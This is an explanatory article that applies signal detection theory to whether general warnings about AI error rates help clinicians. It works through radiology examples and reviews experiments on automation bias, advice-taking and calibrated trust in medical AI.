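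The harm each kind of error does can matter as much as the error rate. If accepting wrong advice did twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the best criterion for the 90% system would move from −0.79 to −0.11. In screening, the harm also depends on the AI's advice, because accepting a false mark leads to a needless recall and accepting a false all-clear misses a cancer. A reader who thinks a missed cancer is the worse error should therefore accept a mark more readily than the absence of one. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) argue in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal, and that the best one for accuracy may be wrong for someone who weighs the outcomes differently.

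People tend to move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment by Aylward, Hales and colleagues in which listeners told high tones from low ones and earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high one. The best threshold was about −0.4, but healthy listeners averaged −0.13 and those with anxiety or low mood +0.05. Locke and Robinson say that adjusting too little, as the healthy listeners did, is common in such experiments. Tel Aviv students working with a red or green light did much the same in Douer and Meyer's study. A clinician who learns an AI's true error rate may therefore also adjust too little.

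People's thresholds for evidence also change for reasons unrelated to a system's accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), users needed less evidence to confirm a suspicion when the design centred on a recommendation than when it centred on hypotheses, although users were about as accurate overall with either design.

A general warning pushes people towards rejecting suggestions, which helps only if they were accepting too many. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted too few in their ten datasets, four of them medical. On average, people adopted 34% of the correct suggestions that contradicted them and rejected 80% of the wrong ones. This gives a d′ (ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones) of about 0.43 and a c (bias towards rejecting) of about +0.63. Among the suggestions that contradicted people, correct ones outnumbered wrong ones by 21 to 13, so with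 such a low d′ the best c would have been about −1.1, close to accepting everything. Pooled averages and two-step experiments can both make people's use of advice look worse than it is, but a stern warning would probably still have made these participants less accurate.

The formula also suggests an explanation for Lai and Tan's result. Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss, the mistakes that come from accepting the wrong suggestions, is not the same as d′ and can change when only the threshold moves. Take the radiologist's 260 disagreements with the 90% system:

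| Criterion | Suggestions accepted | Discrimination loss | Reliance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 150 | 49 cases | 30 cases |
| c = −0.79 | 211 | 35 cases | 31 cases |

When she becomes more willing to accept advice, her discrimination loss falls by more than a quarter, but her reliance loss hardly changes because she goes from accepting too few suggestions to accepting too many. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when participants were told the model's accuracy. The model in that experiment was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time, so participants who learned its accuracy had good reason to follow it more. They may have done so without getting any better at judging its predictions.

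### Warnings that make people look harder

The argument assumes that the clinician's evidence about the case stays the same. A radiologist who has heard that the software misses cancers might search an unmarked image for longer and find a cancer. The warning would then raise her d′ indirectly, by leading her to collect evidence she would otherwise have missed.

Economists study this kind of choice as rational inattention, the idea that people direct their attention to where it is worth the effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, model a person who can combine a machine's input with effortful thinking of her own. They find that even highly accurate input can lead her to think harder, and that this happens when time pressure or multitasking constrains her most. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), also a theoretical paper, is mainly about how advice changes the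 information that a person then gathers. Both papers deal with the effect of advice, but a warning changes how much the advice is worth, so it should also change the incentive to check it.

If the radiologist settled every disagreement without looking at the images again, always following whichever was more accurate, herself or the AI, she would get 950 of 1,000 cases right with an AI that is 95% accurate. Looking again at the images in each disagreement would add only about 2 more. With an AI that is 80% accurate, the same as she is, it would add 63. A warning that lowers her estimate of the AI's accuracy from 95% to 80% therefore gives her a much better reason to look closely. But if the warning lowers it from 80% to 70%, the gain from looking falls to 34, and she has more reason to dismiss the AI and rely on her first reading.

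A motivated clinician also needs time for a second look, and the image has to contain something that a second look can find. In the Nottingham mammography study, readers working unaided had found most of the cancers that the software missed, so searching more carefully might have helped them find some of those they overlooked when using it. If the cancers had been too faint for anyone to see, even the most alarming warning would only have led to more recalls.

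A stated error rate might also help a clinician keep her threshold steady. The simple theory assumes each clinician has a fixed threshold, but someone who doesn't know how good a system is may trust it more after a good catch and less after an obviously wrong mark. If her threshold varies randomly from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.5, her measured d′ drops from 1.03 to 0.92, although she reads each image as well as ever. A reliable error rate could reduce this variation, but the gain would be small and could not raise her d′ above the 1.03 that her evidence supports.

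### Disclosures that differ between cases

The third premise fails when a disclosure describes where the errors fall. In Douer and Meyer's experiment with the quality inspectors, the weaker of the two systems misclassified 31% of both defective and intact items. But only 40% of the items were defective, so a red light, which signalled a defect, was wrong 40% of the time and a green light 23%. An inspector who knows only the 31% figure has to treat both lights alike, but one who knows the separate figures can be more doubtful of red lights, because she can see the colour each time. Douer and Meyer account for this by basing the best threshold for judging an item on the share of defects among items with that colour of light, instead of the overall share.

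The difference is far larger when the disease is rare. Suppose that 6 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and that an AI marks 90% of the women with cancer and 5% of the healthy women. It gives the wrong result for about 5% of all women, but about 90% of the women it marks are healthy, and only about one in 1,600 of those it leaves unmarked has cancer. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how likely either result is to be wrong.

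Errors may also cluster in certain patients. Suppose the 90% system contradicts the radiologist 260 times, and its developer reports more errors in dense breasts, whose tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray. The system is correct in 60 of the 120 contradictions involving dense breasts and in 120 of the other 140. The radiologist can now use a neutral threshold for dense breasts and a very lenient one for the others. Her H over all 260 cases stays near 0.90, while her F falls from 0.61 to 0.45, which raises her overall d′ from 1.03 to about 1.36. She gets ten more cases right in every 1,000, although she is no better at judging marks within either group.

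A breakdown like this still makes one general statement for each group, so it improves discrimination between groups but not within them. Among the dense breasts, any contradiction has an even chance of being wrong, and she still has only her own reading to separate the wrong ones from the right ones. Finer groups would help more, up to the limit of a separate probability for every output, which some systems show as a confidence score. The clinician must also be able to tell which group a patient belongs to, so a figure for tumours under one centimetre is of little use to a reader who can't see a tumour.

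Researchers do not always sort disclosures in this way. In a table of earlier experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classes descriptions of an AI's typical failures as "category-based" information, and disclaimers and highlighting of parts of the answer as "output-based". But a disclaimer whose wording never changes is as general as a sentence in the manual, even if it appears beside each output.

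Some users have no evidence of their own about whether the advice is right, so their d′ is 0. Dividing ln β* by 0 gives a best criterion that is infinitely lenient or infinitely strict, which means they should accept everything or reject everything. Guo and colleagues use this blanket policy as the baseline that any collaboration has to beat. An overall error rate can still help such a user choose between the two policies. Urging her to look harder doesn't help, because she can't tell right advice from wrong by looking. The figures for dense breasts wouldn't improve her accuracy either, because 60 of her answers will be wrong whether she accepts or rejects all 120 contradictions in that group. She would have a reason to depart from accepting everything only in a group where most contradictions were wrong.

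### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people come to rely on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Calibration is how well that trust matches what the machine can do. People overtrust a machine when their trust exceeds its abilities and distrust it when their trust falls short of them.

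They add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if the machine's performance varies widely but her trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or moment in time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some functions or modes more than others. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows moment-to-moment changes in performance instead of only the long-run record.

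A radiologist who learns that an AI is right 90% of the time, and gives every output exactly 90% trust, is perfectly calibrated to the system as a whole. But her trust has no resolution, and she cannot tell which outputs are wrong. A single error rate can correct her overtrust or distrust, but for resolution and specificity she needs information about particular functions, patients or conditions. Lee and See suggest that high functional specificity may require separate information at each level of detail.

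One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The crew's trust may well have matched the system's record up to that day, but they lacked a reason to trust it less during those hours.

Resolution is similar but not identical to discrimination between correct and wrong advice. Lee and See are concerned with differences in capability, as when a system performs well on fatty breasts and badly on dense ones. A clinician might know exactly how well the system performs on each type and still be unable to pick out the false marks among the dense breasts, because that takes evidence about each image. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires this finer ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, and acting on the difference. They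 point out that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well while merely complying with it.

Advice to policymakers tends to concentrate on calibration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes among possible remedies for automation bias helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance and addressing the mental shortcuts behind the bias. Accurate expectations would bring the radiologist's threshold closer to the best one, and knowing where the system fails would also improve her discrimination.

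People who are generally wary of automation do not necessarily catch more of its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that used a complacency scale to measure people's tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do in a given situation.

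## Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, more correct ones rejected

Before a warning made her more sceptical, the radiologist accepted 90% of the correct suggestions that contradicted her and 60% of the wrong ones. Afterwards she accepted 79% and 42%. Whether her patients benefited also depends on how many of these suggestions were correct and how many were wrong, and the numbers are rarely equal. If she sees many more correct suggestions than wrong ones, a small drop in the share of correct ones she accepts can harm patients more than a larger drop in the share of wrong ones helps them.

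### A thousand patients

Suppose she again gets 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right on her own, the AI gets 90% right, and both are wrong in 20 cases. The AI then contradicts her correctly 180 times and wrongly 80 times.

Before the warning, she accepts 48 of the 80 wrong suggestions and rejects 18 of the 180 correct ones. Including the 20 cases that both she and the AI get wrong, she makes 86 errors. After the warning, she accepts about 33 wrong suggestions but rejects about 37 correct ones, and her errors rise to about 91. A hospital that counted only the wrong suggestions she accepted would record a fall of almost a third, even though more patients now have the wrong diagnosis.

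With a worse AI, one that is right in only 70% of cases, the same change in her behaviour reduces her errors from 218 to about 189. When this AI contradicts her, it is usually wrong (240 cases, against 140 where it is right). She and the AI are both wrong in another 60 cases.

The table extends the shift beyond the point she reached after the warning. The middle two columns are for the 90% system, and all figures are rounded.

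| Criterion, c | Correct suggestions rejected (of 180) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 80) | All errors, AI right in 90% | All errors, AI right in 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.77 | 18 | 48 | 86 | 218 |
| −0.30 | 37 | 33 | 91 | 189 |
| 0 | 55 | 24 | 99 | 175 |
| 0.30 | 75 | 17 | 111 | 168 |
| 0.77 | 108 | 8 | 136 | 168 |

Each further increase in scepticism also brings a smaller benefit. Raising the threshold slightly from its starting point lowers F about 2.2 times as fast as it lowers H. By c = −0.30 the ratio has dropped to 1.4. Beyond c = 0, H falls faster than F, and even with the 70% system she has no reason to reject nearly everything.

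Berger and colleagues write the calculation as a formula. With p_C for the share of cases the clinician gets right alone and p_A for the AI's share, it is:

accuracy = p_C × p_A + p_C × (1 − p_A) × (1 − F) + (1 − p_C) × p_A × H

The first term covers the cases where both are right, the second those where she is right and resists the AI, and the third those where she is wrong and gives way to it. A warning raises the second term and lowers the third. Adding the harm of each mistake gives a break-even rule. A warning that changes only her threshold does more good than harm if

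fall in F × number of wrong suggestions × harm of accepting one > fall in H × number of correct suggestions × harm of rejecting one

where both numbers count only the suggestions that contradict her. In the example, F fell by 18.5 percentage points and H by 10.8, a ratio of about 1.7. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the warning therefore pays only when the AI's correct contradictions outnumber its wrong ones by less than 1.7 to 1. With the 90% system they outnumber them by 2.25 to 1.

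That puts the break-even AI accuracy at about 87% for a radiologist who is right in 80% of cases, 80% for a resident who is right in 70%, and 94% for an expert who is right in 90%. If a hospital installs an AI that is 90% accurate and warns the whole department that it makes mistakes, the experts will make fewer errors and everyone else will make more, even if every reader responds to the warning in the same way.

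These figures assume that her errors and the AI's are independent. If she and the 90% system tend to fail on the same images, so that both are wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, they disagree in only 180 cases, and the AI is right in 140 of them. The warning then adds about eight errors instead of five.

### Missed cancers and needless biopsies

A missed cancer is usually worse than a needless biopsy, so a warning that prevented missed cancers could be worth some extra errors. But a general warning does not target the more serious errors. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients have cancer and that the clinician sends everyone she judges to have it for a biopsy. Suppose also that she and the 90% system are each as accurate for patients with cancer as for those without.

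When the AI contradicts her by marking a cancer, it is right 36 times and wrong 64 times. When it contradicts her with an all-clear, it is right 144 times and wrong 16 times. She can shift her threshold by the same amount for every suggestion, or only for one of the two kinds.

| More sceptical of | Missed cancers | Needless biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the warning) | 17.2 | 68.8 |
| Every suggestion | 18.1 | 72.5 |
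| All-clears only | 14.2 | 84.3 |
| Marks only | 21.1 | 57.0 |

Here, a clinician who is sceptical of everything the AI reports catches more of its false all-clears, but she also dismisses more of its correct marks, and overall she misses slightly more cancers. Her scepticism increases the other kind of harm too, so it isn't justified, however much worse a missed cancer is judged to be.

Being sceptical only of the AI's all-clears prevents missed cancers, but leads to about five extra biopsies for each one prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how heavily missed cancers are weighted against extra biopsies, and on how common the disease is. If only 1 patient in 100 had cancer, preventing one missed cancer would take about 130 extra biopsies. Being sceptical only of the AI's marks spares about three patients a biopsy for each additional cancer missed.

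Radiologists' decisions give some idea of how they weigh false positives against false negatives. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to examine chest X-rays, give the probability that each finding was present, and say whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up for it. The researchers could then estimate how likely a finding had to be before each radiologist acted on it. The median radiologist treated a false positive as half as bad as a false negative.

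With that weighting, the radiologist in the example should become more sceptical of marks and keep the same view of all-clears. But the findings in the experiment were clouded areas of lung and abnormalities around the heart, and most doctors would give a missed cancer much more weight than that.

### Readers who already reject too much

All this assumes a reader who starts out accepting 90% of the correct suggestions that contradict her. The people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets accepted far fewer. The datasets cover more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists classifying growths in the bowel. The AI was right 77% of the time.

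If a warning had raised these people's criterion by as much as the radiologist's, H would have fallen from 0.34 to about 0.19 and F from 0.20 to about 0.10. In every 100 cases, they would have accepted between one and two fewer wrong suggestions and rejected about three more correct ones.

Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and the AI each decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. It was more accurate than advising people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. People who were weak at the task gained 8 points and the strongest gained 1.9.

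The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, twice the rate at which people who saw its advice adopted it. But they also sided with it in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong, compared with 20% for people who saw its advice. The two groups were similarly able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (d′ was about 0.48 for the tie-breakers and about 0.43 for people who saw the advice), but the tie-breakers were more inclined to side with the AI (c was −0.31, compared with +0.63).

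Berger and colleagues attribute the weak results of AI advice both to people's difficulty telling right advice from wrong and to their relying on it too little. Judging by these pooled averages, the tie-breaker fixed only the lack of reliance. A second person who did not know the advice separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as people who could study it, and the gain came from accepting more of the AI's answers.

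The procedure needed the second person to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also needs people who can do the task. In the hotel-review dataset, where the tie-breaker's accuracy was close to chance, some forms of AI advice with explanations did better than the procedure.

### Ear images

A study of ear disease shows the same trade-off among clinicians of different ranks. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees in Seoul to sort 100 images of eardrums into chronic infection with a perforated drum, fluid behind the drum, or neither. Three months later, the clinicians sorted the same images again with the AI's answer shown for each. The AI classified 95 of the 100 correctly.

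The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. They adopted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379 (95.9%). They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (31.7%).

The 95.9% mostly reflects the quality of the AI rather than clinicians' judgement. Between 87% and 90% of all the contradicting suggestions were correct, so clinicians who accepted suggestions at random would have been right nearly as often when they accepted one.

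H and F have to be calculated from the counts. An accepted suggestion was correct whenever the final diagnosis was correct, so the clinicians accepted 379 correct suggestions and 16 wrong ones. The AI must have been wrong in the 33 readings where they rejected its answer and were right. The other 71 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. It is uncertain how many of those rejected suggestions were also wrong, because with three possible answers the clinician and the AI could each choose a different wrong one.

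The AI was wrong on 5 images, which gives 65 readings with wrong advice. Clinicians accepted the advice in 16 of these and justifiably rejected it in 33, so at most 16 of the 71 uncertain rejections can have been of wrong advice. The clinicians therefore rejected between 55 and 71 correct suggestions. They accepted 84% to 87% of correct suggestions (H) and 25% to 33% of wrong ones (F), which gives a d′ of roughly 1.5 to 1.8.

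The same reasoning works for each group.

| Readers | H | F | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 0.76–0.79 | 0.13–0.15 | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| 5 senior residents | 0.90–0.94 | 0.20–0.26 | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| 5 junior residents | 0.82–0.85 | 0.36–0.53 | 54.4% | 86.6% |

The professors accepted wrong suggestions least often, only 2 between them, but they also rejected 13 to 15 correct ones, which made up almost half of their 31 final errors. The senior residents accepted wrong suggestions more often than the professors but had higher final accuracy. No group reached the 95% accuracy it would have had by copying the AI's answers.

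The small differences in F mean little because they all come from the same five images. The three-month gap also makes it harder to tell whether clinicians accepted the AI's advice or changed their diagnosis for another reason. In 33 readings, they switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with the correct one, so some of their other changes probably had nothing to do with the advice either. Yi's team also used only images on which two experts had agreed, which are likely to be easier for both clinicians and software.

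### A signal that counts for less when it comes from an AI

People might reject correct advice because they have good private reasons to doubt it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) designed a Danish experiment to rule that out. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, they gave 372 primary care physicians written cases of patients with a suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated it again.

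Half of them learned that the result came from an AI tool that predicts the laboratory culture result from the patient's records, and the other half that it came from a urine dipstick. Both groups read that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so the two results deserved equal weight.

Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their estimate by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those who saw an AI result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. About a third of the AI group barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. Physicians who ignored the tool were more likely to express general distrust of it or to complain that they could not see how it worked. Their antibiotic prescribing in their own practices did not differ noticeably from that of the others.

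Physicians discounted the AI result most when it was negative, which is when it was most informative. With this sensitivity and specificity, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third. A physician who puts the probability of infection at 50% should lower it to 25% after a negative result. According to the fitted model, she would lower it to about 23% after a negative dipstick but only to about 35% after a negative AI result. Physicians who did use the AI result gave positive results full weight but still gave negative ones too little.

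This affected their treatment decisions. After a negative AI result, physicians who had meant to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds than after a negative dipstick. Telling them that the AI makes mistakes would not have helped those patients and might have led to more unnecessary prescriptions.

The experiment had no patients with a known diagnosis, so it can't show whether physicians told right results from wrong ones. The tool was also hypothetical, and the physicians were encountering it for the first time. But they knew its exact error rates, and many still disregarded it.

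### More weight, in the wrong places

In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists probabilities from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they came no closer to the reference diagnosis, which came from a panel of five chest specialists. The AI's probabilities made the radiologists more accurate when they were very low, indicating that a finding was absent, and less accurate when they were in the middle of the range.

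The researchers fitted a model in which a radiologist adds the AI's evidence to her own on a logarithmic scale. Ideally, each would have a weight of 1. The best-fitting weights were 0.88 for her own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. At that weight, an AI prediction that should by itself have multiplied the odds of disease by 8 raised them by a factor of only about 1.7.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why it sometimes did harm. In the model, a radiologist who only undervalues good evidence still gains from it, because she moves in the right direction, though not far enough. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI's reading as independent of her own although both came from the same X-ray.

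Suppose an AI gives a 40% probability for a finding that is present in 20% of patients. On its own, that prediction is a reason for more concern. But if a radiologist has already taken into account a suspicious shadow in the same image, a prediction of only 40% should reassure her. In 22.5% of readings, the radiologist should have adjusted their estimate in the opposite direction from the one the AI's prediction suggested on its own.

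Huang and colleagues found the same error among the Danish physicians. In a second round, some of them saw a dipstick result next to an AI result that already took it into account. These physicians changed their estimates as much as those who knew the two results were separate. When both results were positive, they prescribed almost twice as often as they had after a positive AI result alone.

A warning would not correct this mistake. It might further lower the weight of 0.26 given to the AI, which would limit the harm when the AI's predictions are uncertain but lose the benefit when they are confident. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had already read about how well the AI performed and seen 50 examples of its output. At the end, only 16% of them thought it was inaccurate, so a mistaken belief that the AI was poor can't explain most of their underuse of it.

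### When a warning pushes the wrong way

Under the break-even rule, a clinician should raise her threshold for accepting suggestions if most of those she only just accepts are wrong. If most are right, she should lower it, and a warning moves her threshold in the wrong direction.

The radiologist's borderline suggestions are right about half the time with the 90% system and about one time in five with the 70% system, so she needs a warning only about the 70% system. In Berger and colleagues' data, borderline suggestions were right about twice as often as wrong for the average participant, and four to six times as often for the ear clinicians. These estimates depend on the simple theory's bell-shaped curves, but the margins are wide enough that a general warning would very probably have led both groups to make fewer correct diagnoses.

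How often clinicians reject a system's suggestions can change quickly once they use it every day. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software for finding blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%.

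That could mean they had learned the flags were usually right or had stopped checking them. The study has no independent diagnosis for each scan, so H and F are unknown. The same warning could therefore have been a mistake in the first year and useful in the second, or the reverse.

An average also hides large differences between colleagues. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. Those who opened a moderate share of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, compared with 81% both for those who opened very few and for those who opened the most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who opened very few passed over the alerts, while those who opened the most examined them critically. A warning emailed to the whole department would reach radiologists who already ignore the software as well as those who never question it, and the ones who already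 ignore it may well be the ones who heed the warning.

A hospital could find out whether to encourage readers to accept the AI's suggestions more or less often by keeping a record of disagreements. Readers would note their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and someone would later check which was right. A few hundred disagreements would show whether the AI is more often right or wrong when it contradicts the reader, and how often readers accept its suggestion in each case. Patients whom both the reader and the AI cleared would need no extra work, because a warning does not change those cases.

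Laboratory tests of warnings are easy to misread for the same reason. Researchers often make the simulated AI err far more often than a product in use would, as in the Nottingham mammography study. If the simulated AI is right 70% of the time, the radiologist's extra scepticism leads to 29 more correct diagnoses in every 1,000. In a clinic where the AI is right 90% of the time, the same scepticism leads to five fewer. When an experiment reports H and F separately, readers can redo that calculation with the error rates of their own system.

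## Experiments with warnings and stated error rates

To separate a warning's effect on c from its effect on d′, researchers have to warn only one of two similar groups of clinicians and record H and F for both. Few studies do this. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies from 2013 to 2025 in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen compared results under correct and incorrect advice, but only two measured how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice. The reviewers also excluded 222 papers that had fewer than 30 participants.

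Most of the better-controlled tests of warnings have students and other volunteers judge simplified images. Warnings helped some of these volunteers, but whether they would help clinicians depends partly on how closely the volunteers' task resembled clinical work.

### Warning radiologists by video

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing a general warning on practising radiologists. In this online experiment, 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe, read 15 mammograms and gave each breast a BI-RADS category. They could click a button to see a suggestion from what they believed was a real AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong, four too high and four too low.

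In one experiment, one group of radiologists first watched a video in which experts described what AI can do in medicine, a second watched one about its pitfalls and limitations, a third watched one that covered both, and a fourth watched nothing. Diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the four groups. Across the whole experiment, which included three more groups in a separate comparison of explanations, radiologists chose the right category for 78% of breasts when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

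The radiologists agreed with 79% of the correct suggestions and about 65% of the wrong ones. Treating those figures as H and F gives a d′ of about 0.4. This is probably too high, because the figures include breasts on which a radiologist would have given the same answer without the AI. When the radiologists' answers differed from the AI's suggestions, they were right only 30% of the time.

The experiment was too small to show that the videos had no effect on c or d′. If the researchers divided the 92 radiologists evenly, each group had about 13 people, who together judged about 100 wrong suggestions. The difference in d′ between two such groups has a standard error of at least 0.21. A video that doubled d′ from 0.4 to 0.8 would have had only about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result.

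The way the researchers measured error may also have hidden an effect. When they compared radiologists with little and with much experience of such software, they reported average errors of 0.05 and 0.06 of a BI-RADS category. More than a third of all answers were wrong, so the averages could be that small only because answers above the right category cancelled out answers below it. If the researchers compared the video groups in the same way, they could hardly have detected a fall in over-reliance, because they had balanced the AI's errors between too high and too low.

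There are some signs that the pitfalls video didn't put radiologists off the AI. Of the correct answers that radiologists reached without opening the AI's suggestion, 6% came from the group that had watched the pitfalls video and 25% from the group that had watched the balanced one. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that a general message about AI had little influence compared with the images and suggestions in front of the radiologists, 71% of whom had never used such software.

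A trial would have to be much larger to settle the question. Suppose clinicians accept 90% of correct and 60% of wrong suggestions, like the radiologist in the earlier examples, and disagree with the AI as often as the people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. Researchers would then need at least 46 readers per group, each reading 100 cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 in d′. Differences in skill between readers would raise that number.

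### A one-line disclaimer and 20 hours of training

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a short warning, like those on most chatbots, with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half of them also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

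The researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither right nor wrong. The experiment therefore measures only how willing students were to follow advice, which the notice did not detectably change. The results are compatible with the notice halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. Kıyak and colleagues think the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could barely lower their trust. The students gave its advice about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments. Among those who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, against 51% of the others. The notice may have prompted a little more thought, but the difference fell just short of significance.

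Training gives clinicians much more information about AI's failings than a warning can. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

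Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with unaltered answers and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered answers and 76.1% with the planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians with planted errors were right about 62% of the time on the three misleading ones. Wrong advice therefore did not always lead them to a wrong diagnosis, though some may have avoided it by never consulting ChatGPT. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted it.

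Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the comparison shows how bad advice affected trained physicians, but not whether the training helped them. There is little other evidence on teaching clinicians about AI. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, education did not change clinicians' trust in AI. In two others, clinicians who knew more about AI made decisions that were no better than their colleagues', or were worse.

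### Keeping the AI's answer on file

A radiologist may also follow wrong advice because disagreeing feels risky. If she overrules the AI and misses a cancer, a lawyer can later point to the AI's answer if it is in the patient's file. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether this risk affects radiologists' decisions by changing only what they believed would happen to the AI's results.

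Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, each at least a month after the last, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the second and third, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray normal or abnormal. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on file in one of these sessions but not in the other. The AI missed 4 of the cancers and flagged 8 patients without cancer. The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth did not fully believe the researchers' cover story. The table gives the radiologists' error rates on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong.

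| Session | Missed cancers, when the AI missed them too | Needless scans, when the AI flagged a healthy patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results stay on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |

The unaided session can serve as a first opinion, as in Berger and colleagues' calculation. The radiologists accepted 71% of the false alarms that contradicted their first opinion when the results stayed on file and 60% when they did not. For missed cancers, the figures were 31% and 25%. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms but not for missed cancers, and both differences were very small in absolute terms. With five radiologists each judging eight falsely flagged X-rays, the two instructions differed by about two of 40 readings.

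The instruction could not help a radiologist decide whether a particular X-ray showed a tumour, so the theory predicts a change in c and not in d′. The fall in F fits that prediction, but confirming it would require evidence that the radiologists also rejected more of the AI's correct answers when no record was kept. Bernstein and colleagues report that, under every instruction, radiologists were more accurate with correct advice than without AI, but their main comparison of the two instructions concerns wrong advice.

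In the last session, the AI also drew a box around any area it marked as suspicious. Radiologists missed the four cancers that the AI had labelled normal 20.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% without the boxes. This session always came last, so the radiologists had also had the most practice with the images.

A record in an experiment carries no legal risk, so the effect could be larger in a hospital. But a hospital that deleted the AI's results to encourage readers to judge independently would also lose its record of when they disagreed with the AI.

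### Stated accuracy

In several experiments, clinicians were told how accurate an AI was. Radiologists in Bernstein's study were told that the system scored above 0.85 on a standard measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists in Agarwal's study and Danish physicians in Huang's also received performance figures. Within each study, all participants received the same information, so the results can't show what effect the figures had.

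One study in Jackson and colleagues' review did test this, and clinicians trusted the AI more after seeing its performance figures. An accuracy figure serves as a warning only to people who expected better, and it gives clinicians who expected worse a reason to trust the AI more.

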